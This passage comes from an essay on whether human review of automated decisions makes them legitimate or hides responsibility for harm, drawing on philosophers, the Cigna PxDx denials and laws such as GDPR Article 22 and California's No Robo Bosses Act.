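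### Someone to bear the weight

Another argument is that we owe people a human decision-maker, at least when the stakes are high. Shany (2023), in *From digital rights to international human rights*, lists moral claims that support a legal right to one. They include concerns about arbitrary power and about people having no part in the process. They also include the claims that algorithms lack empathy and offend human dignity by replacing people with their "data shadows".

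Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, develops the point about dignity. She argues that something is missing even if a machine always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. When a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, she thinks a person who appreciates what this means for that particular life should make and communicate the decision. She calls this bearing the moral weight. Someone who only reports a machine's output doesn't bear it, because they haven't endorsed the judgment as their own.

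Susienka argues that without such a person, the defendant or patient doesn't receive what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect we owe people simply because they are moral agents. An unbiased machine judge would treat every defendant alike, but it could not recognise any of them as an equal, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share their vulnerability.

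Susienka's argument is strongest where someone already has a duty to the person concerned. A doctor has duties to her patients and a judge to the defendants in his court, and they may fail in those duties by handing a decision to a machine, even if the machine decides correctly. Susienka also worries that people who hand decisions over may lose the capacity to judge. They also no longer have to face what a law does to actual people, which is one of the things that makes us ask whether the law is any good. That loss would matter a great deal, but it would affect later decisions, not the one handed over, so it doesn't count against the independence claim.

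It isn't clear how much a person has to do to bear the weight of a decision. Susienka doubts that having an expert check the machine's output, with the power to override it, would protect the dignity of those affected. The expert would be under pressure to agree with the machine, and the arrangement would still put distance between the decider and the person affected. So her argument gives little support to review that consists of a quick signature, which is the easiest kind to add.

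In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make a related argument about weapons that select their own targets. They first argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgment, which requires abilities, such as moral imagination, that machines can't have. They then suppose, for the sake of argument, that a machine could choose targets as well as a good soldier or better.

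Purves and colleagues imagine a racist who wants to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country goes to war, justly, against a state where most people belong to that group. He enlists, obeys the laws of war and kills only enemy soldiers whom he is entitled to kill. They think something is still wrong with this, because he kills out of hatred, and that commanders would have reason to send someone with better motives if they could. An autonomous weapon doesn't hate anyone, but it doesn't act for the right reasons either, because it doesn't act for reasons at all.

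They conclude that such a weapon's decisions would be morally deficient in at least one respect, which is a weaker claim than that they would be impermissible. Scanlon could say that the racist, like the doctor who relishes his patient's death, has an appalling attitude but still acts permissibly. And if the weapon would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would, the army would find it hard to explain to the families of the dead that it used soldiers because they had better motives.

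Tasioulas considers a proposal to replace appeal judges with software. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, thinks the result is what matters, and would accept an AI judge if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. Tasioulas replies that a court should reach its decision because the law requires that decision. He mentions an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies based on whether the picture contained snow, which gave mostly correct answers for a bad reason. Similarly, software might predict the outcome of a patent case from the names of the judge and the law firms, and other software might then write a persuasive legal opinion. The losing party would get an explanation that had nothing to do with why they lost.

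Better engineering might solve that problem, such as by building systems whose rules people can read, but Tasioulas thinks the software would still lack answerability and reciprocity. A human judge commits to a decision and can answer for it, and the loser can value this even while thinking the judge completely wrong. The designers of an AI judge would answer for the system in general, to everyone it affects, but none of them would have decided the loser's case. There is reciprocity between a judge and a citizen because both use reason to work out what the law requires and guide their conduct by it, and a trial brings them together to do so.

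He doesn't claim that these values always outweigh other considerations. More consistent decisions or shorter queues might sometimes justify using software, and he would judge each proposal separately. He expects critics to object that actual human judges often explain themselves badly and are hard to hold to account. He replies that this needs investigating and that, even if it is true, we can at least hope for better from a human judge.

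### Huq's alternative

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American legal scholar Huq (2020) examines possible justifications for such a right when the state grants benefits or uses coercion, and finds none sufficient. He points out that people already design and train these systems. So those who demand a human decision must mean human involvement after the machine has classified someone, and they need to explain why the timing matters. Tasioulas's distinction between answering for a system and answering for a case is one explanation.

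Huq thinks the argument from dignity assumes, without evidence, that a human decider respects people more than a machine does. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may hear about your failings in public, judge you in a few minutes and take a dislike to you. You would avoid that if a machine made the decision. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks meeting an official is dignified in itself. It is less effective against Susienka, who can say that the stranger, too, failed to give you the recognition you deserved. She also accepts that people who have suffered from biased officials might reasonably prefer the machine.

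Another argument is that the state has no moral claim on our obedience unless it lets us take part in the proceedings that affect us. Huq doesn't find this compelling, and he sees little support in American law for a right to take part for its own sake. But he concedes in a footnote that he has no complete answer to the argument, since he offers no full theory of what makes a state legitimate.

Huq spends more time on Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious person looked into her case and found the mistake. If everyone who was refused could get the same help, applicants whom the system had correctly turned down, whom Huq calls Elizabeth Taylors, could appeal too. People with money and education are more likely to appeal, whether or not they deserve to win. A reviewer who can't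 tell the Catherines from the Elizabeths will reverse some correct decisions. A family that needs the housing may then go without it or, in a bail case, a dangerous defendant may go free and hurt someone. Huq believes that human review generally adds more errors than it removes. He would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, made by a system that meets standards of due process, privacy and equality. Audits would be used to find faults in the system as a whole.

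If he is right about the errors, that is a strong reason not to create a general right to human review, but it does not affect the independence claim.

A well-calibrated machine would not help Ruth either. Huq observes that when the law lists in advance the only facts that count, a human reviewer can rarely add anything, because whatever else the claimant mentions is legally irrelevant. Ruth's carer is not among the facts that count, so the agency's software will cut her benefit more reliably as it gets better at applying the rule.

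Huq also says that governments shouldn't use machines for decisions that involve morally charged judgments. This concedes quite a lot to Purves and colleagues, and the remaining disagreement is largely about which decisions involve such judgments. Huq thinks machines could plausibly handle welfare claims and the predictions used in bail and sentencing. Susienka could reply that even if the prediction is purely statistical, the choice to lock someone up because of it is a moral judgment.

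A more recent sceptic, Adams-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reviews the aims of the existing European right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has "failed on all counts". Rather than leave everything to better machines, he proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop", which would shift attention from reviewing individual cases towards reviewing the system's design and ways of contesting decisions.

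A human decision is also hard to define. *The right to human decision*, which compares the forms of the right that governments have endorsed, warns that the line between human and AI decisions is often unclear and will become less clear as people and machines decide together. It covers rights to contest a machine's decision before a human, to opt out of machine decisions, and to keep machines out of some decisions entirely. An official who hears such a challenge might just glance at the machine's score and adopt it. The official's signature wouldn't show whether they had borne the weight of the decision in Susienka's sense.

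### What power is for, how people use it, and who holds it

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) starts from power rather than the qualities of a human decider. The agency can take £300 a month from Ruth, and she has no comparable power over it. He thinks that anyone who governs others in this way must be able to justify what the power is used for, how it is used and who uses it.

Lazar argues that good ends are not enough. Even if a ruler treats people well, their liberty is insecure when nothing constrains the ruler, because they are still at risk of wrongful interference later. If they can't hold the ruler to account, they aren't the ruler's equals. And if the ruler alone decides which ends are good, they aren't governing themselves. Lazar accepts that in a grave emergency the ends may matter enough to override these objections, but he thinks such cases should be rare.

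Lazar uses the example of the Facebook Oversight Board, a form of human review in which members judge disputes about what people may post. He says that their decisions often seem reasonable and their procedures impeccable. But he thinks that authority to govern has to come from the people who are governed, through democratic procedures. The board's power comes from the company that chose to create it, so on his view it lacks the right to decide even when it decides well and carefully.

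The question about ends has the same answer in both versions of Ruth's case. The agency uses its power to save money by counting what she pays her carer as money she could live on, and saving money this way doesn't justify the harm.

The signature makes a small difference to how the agency uses its power, because somebody has checked the pension figure. Lazar values procedural limits partly because they give people some power over those who govern them, but Ruth has no power over the official, who works for the agency. An independent tribunal that she could call on and the agency had to obey would do much more for her standing, even in a month when it ruled against her.

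Whether the agency has authority to make the cut depends on where the rule came from. If an elected legislature passed it, the agency may have authority to apply it in both versions. If the agency's managers invented it, the agency lacks authority in both, because managers can't give an official a power they don't have.

An agency correctly withdrew Leon's benefit under a fair rule, so the cut itself was not wrong. But suppose that managers with no authority to make rules had adopted this one in secret, and that nobody could challenge it. On Lazar's view, the agency would then have wronged Leon, even though a properly authorised agency could have made the same cut without wronging him. Public approval of the rule and a right of appeal might have prevented that wrong. This does not imply that an official had to read Leon's file. Lazar's concerns are about a whole arrangement of power, and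 elections, courts and tribunals might meet them even if software handled most individual cases.

### Whether a human can make a wrongful decision right

If these arguments succeed, a decision with good content can be wrong because no human made it, approved it or could answer for it. It doesn't follow that a decision with bad content becomes right when a human makes it, because on these arguments a decision is permissible only if nobody has a decisive objection to what it does to people and the right people made it in an acceptable way.

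The logic would not help if making *P* true could also make *C* true. This happens when a patient agrees to surgery, because agreeing removes the objection to the incision. So we have to check whether a human decider can similarly remove an objection on somebody else's behalf.

Tasioulas says that the value of reciprocity between judges and citizens may shrink or disappear if the content of the law is grossly unjust. On his account, a fair hearing under such a law may lose its usual value, and he never suggests that the hearing could redeem the law.

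Acting for the right reasons doesn't seem to help either. If a cut is unjustified, there aren't good enough reasons for making it, so a reviewer can't make it for good enough reasons. A reviewer who sincerely believes that such reasons exist might be excused from blame.

As for recognition, suppose that Ruth's official has the power to restore the £300, visits her, understands exactly what she will lose, and still refuses. Some people would rather hear this from someone who took the trouble to visit. Others would find it worse than a letter from a machine, because somebody has looked at their life and decided that it matters less than the saving. Susienka argues that a correct answer can lack something when no human bears its weight, but she doesn't argue that a wrong answer becomes correct when a human does.

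Lazar's account is lopsided in the same way. He accepts that sufficiently important ends can make up for bad procedure in an emergency, but he doesn't describe any circumstances in which good procedure makes up for bad ends.

Estlund provides the most difficult case in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), where he argues that a soldier can have a duty to fight in an unjust war if the political process behind the order was an honest and reasonably reliable attempt to find out whether the war was just. He compares the soldier to a jailer who has to carry out the sentence after a proper trial, even though the jury made a mistake.

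Suppose software finds Mara guilty of a robbery she did not commit, and a jailer locks her up on that basis alone. Now suppose instead that a jury considers the software's finding along with the rest of the evidence and makes the same mistake, and the same jailer locks her up under the same conditions for the same number of years. Many people would say the jailer acts wrongly in the first case but permissibly in the second. If they are right, human review has made it permissible for the jailer to do something to Mara that should not happen to her. Even the narrower claim about what decisions do to people then has an exception for those who carry out other people's decisions.

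The exception doesn't mean that the verdict made Mara's imprisonment right. If the real robber confesses, the state still has to release her and clear her name, and it probably owes her compensation for the years she lost. The Okafors, who lost a fair lottery, have no such claim, because their result was never a mistake. Ruth is in Mara's position. If the legislature passed the rule and later admits that it should have allowed for care, it ought to pay her back, whether or not an official signed the letter.

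A jury also asks whether the defendant committed the crime, and the answer determines whether she deserves prison. The official asked whether Ruth's pension was £1,200, but never had to ask whether she should lose her care.

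## How review can hide responsibility for a harm

Suppose Ruth phones the agency to ask why she has lost £300 a month, and a clerk correctly tells her that a trained official reviewed her file and confirmed the decision. But Ruth wants to know why the rule ignores what she pays her carer, and the official had no say in that. If she hangs up thinking that somebody considered her care and decided against her, she will probably complain about the official or give up, and the people who wrote the rule won't have to explain it.

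Critics call it laundering when review hides responsibility for a harm. People can easily make this accusation against any procedure they dislike, so the term needs a definition that excludes some procedures.

### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019) offer such a definition in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. They begin with an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks the ship. The captain's job was to keep the ship safe, the drinking helped cause the wreck, and the captain was capable of knowing better, unless an illness led to the drinking. For Rubel and colleagues, being responsible in this way means that other people may ask for your reasons and you ought to give them, and laundering is a way of avoiding that.

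Their main example is the head of a university department who wants to abolish phlogiston studies (phlogiston is a substance that chemists once thought burning things released). She has the authority to abolish the subject herself but doesn't want to face the people who teach it. So she hands the curriculum to a committee of colleagues who she knows want to abolish it, and when the teachers complain, she says it was the committee's decision. On the definition, someone launders their agency when five conditions hold:

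1. They are morally responsible for some area of activity, as the head is for the curriculum.
2. They give a process, person or organisation a part in causing what happens there. The committee does the abolishing.
3. They imply that this process or person has some morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability. People expect a committee to weigh the evidence.
4. They thereby obscure how much they caused themselves. The teachers can't see that the head arranged the result.
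5. Because of that, they fail to account properly for something they are responsible for. The head explains why there was a committee but not why she wanted the subject gone.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Another head of department wants to abolish the subject and knows that any committee will do so, because hardly anyone supports the subject. But she sets up the committee because she believes departments should govern themselves. She owes her colleagues an explanation only for letting the committee decide, and she can give a true one.

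Rubel and colleagues respond to the objection that "laundering" is just a metaphor by saying that criminals don't literally wash money either. Criminals mix the money with the takings of an honest business so that nobody can tell where it came from.

On this definition, laundering is a separate wrong from whatever it conceals. Rubel and colleagues assume that abolishing phlogiston studies is acceptable, but they still think the first head of department wronged her colleagues. Harm can also occur without laundering. Suppose Ruth's letter says that ministers chose to ignore care costs to save money, and that the official checked only her pension. The agency has then laundered nothing, but Ruth is still harmed, because she still spends three mornings a week in bed.

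### Houston's teachers and Uber's drivers

In 2012, the Houston Independent School District set out to fire its least effective teachers. It identified them with EVAAS, a proprietary system that uses students' annual test results to estimate how much each teacher contributed to their progress. In the first three years, the district got rid of between 20% and 25% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Teachers had no way to audit their scores. If somebody found a mistake, the district would not correct it, because that meant paying to reanalyze every teacher, which might have changed everyone else's score. When the teachers sued, the district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of student progress.

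Rubel and colleagues think this meets all five conditions. The district was responsible for hiring and firing, gave EVAAS a part in those decisions, and vouched for the system's reliability. But measuring students' progress is different from measuring how much of it is due to their teacher. Rubel and colleagues cite an American Statistical Association statement that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on these test scores, and that rankings based on the scores are unstable. By talking about student progress, the district obscured its choice to fire teachers over results they may barely have influenced. It told these teachers they were ineffective, which was probably not the real explanation for their scores.

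This verdict depends on the statistical criticism. If EVAAS had measured teaching well, "you were ineffective" might have been an adequate reason, although the teachers still couldn't have checked it.

Uber's app reminds drivers how close they are to their own earnings goal for a shift, and offers them the next passenger before they have dropped off the current one. Some drivers and other critics find this manipulative. Rubel and colleagues say the practice isn't laundering, at least in its milder forms, because Uber's part in it is plain to see and the company openly described these features as ways to encourage driving. The fourth and fifth conditions are therefore not met.

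They reach a different verdict on a similar-looking feature that tells drivers when to expect higher "surge" fares. When enough drivers respond, the shortage ends and the higher fares disappear. Uber had designed the system that attracted the drivers and then paid them the ordinary rate, though its chief executive at the time said the market was setting the price.

### Hiding bias, and hiding that a decision needs a defence

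A process can also hide bias in a decision. Rubel and colleagues quote Maciej Ceglowski, who told a 2016 conference that machine learning is "like money laundering for bias". Suppose the police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily than others and so make more arrests there. Software that learns from the arrest records will send the police back to the same streets. It may treat every record alike, which makes the result look neutral to anyone who doesn't ask how the police came to make those arrests.

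Rubel and colleagues treat bias laundering as a form of agency laundering, but the first seems possible without the second. A police chief could say, "I chose this software and I answer for everything it does," and sincerely believe that its map shows where the crime is. Everyone would know who was responsible, but the map would still disguise the bias. An officer who checked that the software had counted the arrests correctly would make the disguise more convincing.

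People can also focus so much on a process that they stop asking whether anyone should be making the decision at all. In *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, Zalnieriute (2023) criticises excessive focus on procedural safeguards and the assumption that transparency and due process are enough to restrain those in power. She accepts that procedures can make decisions more accurate, consistent and fair. But people who disagree about whether a practice is acceptable can often agree on safeguards for it, and discussing the safeguards lets them avoid the harder argument. Courts, for example, can examine how strict the procedures for surveillance are without deciding whether the surveillance is necessary or proportionate.

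Zalnieriute also cites psychological research, dating back to the 1980s, that found people's sense of justice depends more on the procedure than on the outcome. If so, a company can make a policy more acceptable without changing it, by adding a procedure that looks fair. She thinks Facebook's Oversight Board works like this, because it reviews individual decisions and not the company's overarching policies.

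Something similar could happen to Ruth. The agency might consult disability charities for a year about how much training its officials need and whether letters should name the official who signed. The charities would win several improvements, but they and the agency might never discuss care costs. In the mulching satire, the researchers likewise improve the killing system's fairness and its appeals process without asking whether it should kill anyone.

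Zalnieriute goes further and calls procedural fetishism an intentional strategy of companies and states. That is harder to establish, since a sincere reformer could cause the same distraction. It is also hard to know whether people would have argued about the underlying policy if nobody had offered them a safeguard. Zalnieriute mentions American cities that have suspended the use of facial recognition, and the European Union's list of prohibited AI systems, so an interest in procedure doesn't always prevent bans. Bans also need procedures for finding out who is breaking them.

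### Blaming the nearest person

In most of the cases that Rubel and colleagues discuss, people shift responsibility onto a machine. An institution can also shift it onto a person, such as a nominal reviewer, much as the head of department shifted it onto her colleagues. Rubel and colleagues' definition allows for this because its second condition covers persons as well as processes.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) writes that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish says this can happen by accident or by design, and compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

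One of her examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, and video showed her looking down just before the crash. The local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported preliminary findings that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo whose built-in automatic braking would probably have stopped it in time, but Uber's software disabled that feature while it was controlling the car.

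Elish doesn't claim that operators are blameless. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators made a partial meltdown worse by shutting off emergency pumps. But no instrument in the control room directly showed the cooling water level, and managers had put up with a recurring blockage for weeks.

The operator doesn't always get the blame, either. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians may also have escaped blame because they had almost no way of knowing what was wrong. This suggests that a reviewer who could in theory have stopped a decision is easier to blame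 than one who plainly couldn't. Giving reviewers more formal power without better information may therefore mainly make them better scapegoats.

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight move accountability from agency leaders and software vendors to front-line staff. Leaders can praise the algorithm when it works and blame the operator when it doesn't. Austria's public employment service, for example, has promoted an algorithm for assessing jobseekers as objective and precise, but has responded to public concern by calling it a mere "second opinion" that a person must review.

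After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, representatives of the three companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the police officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", said that facial recognition had not failed, and noted that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But the chief's department, not the officers who ran the search, had chosen to use a system known to be inaccurate on Black faces in the American city with the largest share of Black residents, although many people opposed it.

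The chief's statement fits the definition of laundering quite well. He was responsible for the department's methods, and he drew attention away from the decision to adopt the system and toward an investigation that was supposed to be a careful human check. He had been frank elsewhere about how often the system was wrong, so it is harder to say he was hiding its faults. But the inaccuracy was a reason to ask why his officers were using the system at all, and he didn't answer that question by disciplining two of them.

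Green thinks that oversight would reduce the accountability of leaders and vendors even if it were a reliable form of quality control. This seems too strong, because blaming a detective for a careless investigation doesn't prevent anyone from also blaming the police chief for buying the software. Whether leaders escape blame depends on what investigators, courts or journalists ask after something goes wrong.

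### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong published an investigation for ProPublica into how the American health insurer Cigna denied claims. According to former employees, software flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

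The system, called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), mostly covered tests and treatments costing a few hundred dollars. Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023), a summary of the investigation, adds that former employees said Cigna knew many patients would pay the bill to avoid the trouble of appealing. A former official who helped devise the system told ProPublica that his team thought it might be in a legal grey zone, and that the company's lawyers had approved it.

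Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. Cigna also said it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California later that year. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), they accuse the company of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* also quotes their allegation that Cigna's policies falsely promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary.

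The courts have established little so far. In March 2025, a judge allowed part of the case to continue. Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed all six named plaintiffs' claims for the benefits themselves because they had not alleged enough facts, but let them try again. As Courthouse News explains, he dismissed three plaintiffs' remaining claims because Cigna said PxDx had not evaluated their cases, and a ruling at this stage doesn't decide who is right. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken the federal law on employee benefits. The case was still open in September 2025, when the court issued an order protecting confidential material.

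If the patients are right, Cigna's use of its doctors meets the five conditions. The company was responsible for deciding claims, and it gave doctors a part in denying them. Its policies led patients to expect a medical judgment. A patient whose claim was denied would think a doctor had considered it, when Cigna had used its list of acceptable pairings to decide it. The patient would not know to ask Cigna to defend the list. If Cigna is right that its doctors did examine the claims, the third condition holds but there may have been nothing to hide.

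We can't tell from either version how many of the denials were wrong. Some of the tests may have been unnecessary. In those cases, Cigna would have misled patients about who judged their claims, but it would not have refused them anything it owed them. A doctor who opened the file might have noticed if a clinic had typed the wrong diagnosis code. If the list left out a test that a patient's condition justified, the doctor would also have needed permission to disregard the list.

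### Records, reasons and someone to question

The doctors' involvement also helped to expose the system. ProPublica calculated a review time from documents, and a doctor who had worked there described the clicking. If the software had sent out denials by itself, there would have been no review to time and no such witness, and patients could not have sued over a broken promise of a doctor's judgment.

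Reviewers can also give reasons and answer when challenged. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on an Australian public law blog, argues that the law should often require a person to state the reasons for an automated decision in response to the arguments of those affected, especially now that chatbots can simulate reasoning. A chatbot could write Ruth a fluent paragraph about fairness to taxpayers that had nothing to do with why the rule ignores care. If she could question an official at a hearing, the official might have to admit that nobody had given a reason. That would not restore her money, but she could take the admission to a journalist or her member of parliament.

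An explanation addressed only to the individual may not help much. The agency could truthfully tell Ruth that she would have kept her full top-up if her pension had been £900. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that telling people what would have had to be different leaves them dependent on experts and officials, and that explanation should instead help the public scrutinise those in power. In Ruth's case, the public would need to know how many people with carers had lost money and why the people who wrote the rule thought that acceptable.

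Records can also protect the institution that keeps them. *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* argues that focusing on documentation can lead people to mistake symbolic compliance for compliance with the law. For example, ten thousand signed forms confirming the pension figures would look impressive in court even though none of them mentioned a carer.

### Telling exposure from concealment

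Two agencies might both apply the rule that cut Ruth's top-up and have an official review every file. At one, the official can only record on the form whether the figures are right. At the other, the official can also suspend a cut that seems unjust and refer the rule to the people who wrote it, who must publish a reply. The second agency's review is much more likely to expose the harm, because the official can record it and the people who wrote the rule have to respond.

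But the power to reject the rule isn't sufficient. Officials may never use it because they have two minutes per file, or because their managers count every suspended cut against them. The agency could then defend the rule by saying that experienced staff were free to object and hardly ever did. We would want to know what happened to the officials who did object before accepting that as evidence for the rule. The power isn't strictly necessary either, since an official who can only check figures may still tell a newspaper about the carers.

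What happens to the rule after a reversal also matters. Rogin reported for PBS News Hour that American health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about two in every thousand. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies a certain scan to 1,000 people, two of them appeal, and it pays them both. The insurer has corrected every denial that was appealed, but 998 people still haven't been paid, and the two most likely to complain have no further reason to. If the insurer instead treats the two reversals as evidence against its rule, it will change the rule and look for the other 998.

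The people affected need to know what the reviewer checked and who can change the parts the reviewer didn't check. According to Cigna, PxDx never evaluated the claims of three of the people who sued the company over it. If that is true, they could not tell from their denials what had decided their cases, so it was hard to know what to challenge. Ruth's agency could avoid this by adding two sentences to its letter, one saying that the official checked only her pension and the other naming whoever decided to leave out the cost of care.

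## What laws allow because a human reviews, and what they forbid regardless

Ruth's agency may have a legal reason to add an official to her case, whether or not it thinks the official's review is useful. Several laws restrict decisions that software makes alone and lift the restriction once a person takes part. Others forbid certain practices no matter who reviews them. Lawmakers and judges have therefore had to decide what human review can excuse. Their decisions show which answers people have been willing to enforce, but they can't prove a moral claim, since legislatures have authorised many terrible things and must also consider cost, lobbying and what an inspector can check.

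### Credit scores and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must normally be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

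If Ruth lived in an EU country and software cut her top-up without anyone looking at her file, the agency would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, probably a statute authorising automated cuts. If an official took a real part in the decision, Article 22 would not apply and the agency could make the same cut without an exception. Either way, the agency would have to handle her data fairly and accurately and have a legal basis for using it.

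Whether Ruth's official takes a real part in the decision is debatable. Green quotes guidance from European data protection authorities that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Checking Ruth's pension figure is more than a token gesture. But if a regulator accepted that check as meaningful, the check would have lifted the restriction even though it never addressed her complaint.

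The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, first interpreted Article 22 in a case about credit scores, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to say which factors it used or how much each counted. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

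If SCHUFA was right about that, OQ could not use Article 22 to get an explanation from anybody, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything and the lender generally wouldn't know how the score worked. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied. The German court seriously doubted that German law supplied one, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their production.

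After this ruling, a low score doesn't count as mere information just because a bank employee looks at it and clicks "refuse". If the employee instead studies OQ's income and debts, gives the score little weight and still refuses the loan, the score has not determined the refusal, so on the court's reasoning Article 22 would not cover it. The court measured human involvement by its influence on the decision, which is much harder to fake than a signature. It did not consider whether OQ should have been given the loan.

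### Britain moves the human to the end

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) has since replaced Article 22. The new provisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework built on safeguards.

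Under the new rules, an organisation can make most significant decisions without human involvement. It must tell people about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In most cases, the law therefore no longer requires a case review before the decision and relies on an appeal after it. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that this removed an existing right not to have computers make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement.

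The older approach still applies to decisions that rest wholly or partly on especially sensitive data, such as health data. An organisation can't leave these decisions to software unless the person has explicitly consented, or the decision serves a substantial public interest and has a basis in a contract or the law. Ruth's top-up is a disability benefit, so she could argue that the cut rests partly on health data. The agency could reply that it only did arithmetic on her pension. If the agency is right, no human needs to see her file until she complains.

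The Act also sets different standards for different organisations. For a council or a bank, a decision is solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in it. For the intelligence services, it is "entirely automated" only if the process gave nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. So if an officer could have stopped a decision but never looked at it, the decision would be solely automated at a council but apparently not entirely automated at an intelligence service. Police forces may withhold the usual safeguards, including the person's chance to object, for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if somebody instead meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

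Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that there is or isn't meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case. A minister could in principle declare that checks like the one on Ruth's pension count as meaningful involvement in law, even if the official did nothing differently.

### Firing people in California

California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes the law's aim as preventing abuses through human oversight of workplace AI (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026).

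The bill text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) requires an employer that relies "primarily" on a system's output to direct a person to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if it can't corroborate it, or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

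Suppose Dana packs 80 boxes an hour in a warehouse where the target is 100, and software recommends firing her. Her manager checks the scanner log. If the scanner was broken for half the week, the output is inaccurate and the employer can't use it. If Dana was slow because she was training two new colleagues, the output is arguably incomplete, so this manager can do more than Ruth's official could. But if the scanner worked, Dana had no other duties and the target is more than a healthy person can sustain, the manager can truthfully corroborate the output. The employer may then fire her, which it could not have done on the software's recommendation alone.

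Dana would receive a notice saying that a human had reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The notice must tell her whom to contact and that she can ask for a description of her own data, but it doesn't have to say who set the target.

The same law contains prohibitions that apply even when a human corroborates the software's output. Employers may not use these systems to infer a worker's protected status, such as race or disability, or to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights. If software predicts that Dana will join a union and the employer fires her for it, a manager's confirmation that she was about to join doesn't make the firing legal and is further evidence against the employer.

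National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law doesn't explain when an employer "primarily relies" on a system, and predicts litigation about it. An employer that gave the output slightly less weight than that might not have to corroborate it. But once a worker shows that the employer used such a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer would have to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the output.

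### Forty-one policies

Laws like these are common. For his survey of policies on human oversight, Green searched for recent legislation on AI and privacy, followed leads in academic papers and news stories, and collected documents from the makers and managers of two controversial kinds of American risk tool. One kind scores criminal defendants, and the other helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. He kept 41 documents and sorted them by the main principle each one emphasised.

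| Approach | Documents | What they are | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 20 laws or bills | The GDPR |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | 1 law, 3 pieces of guidance, 10 documents about the risk tools | A tool's developer telling judges that they need not follow it |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 laws or bills, 5 pieces of guidance | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

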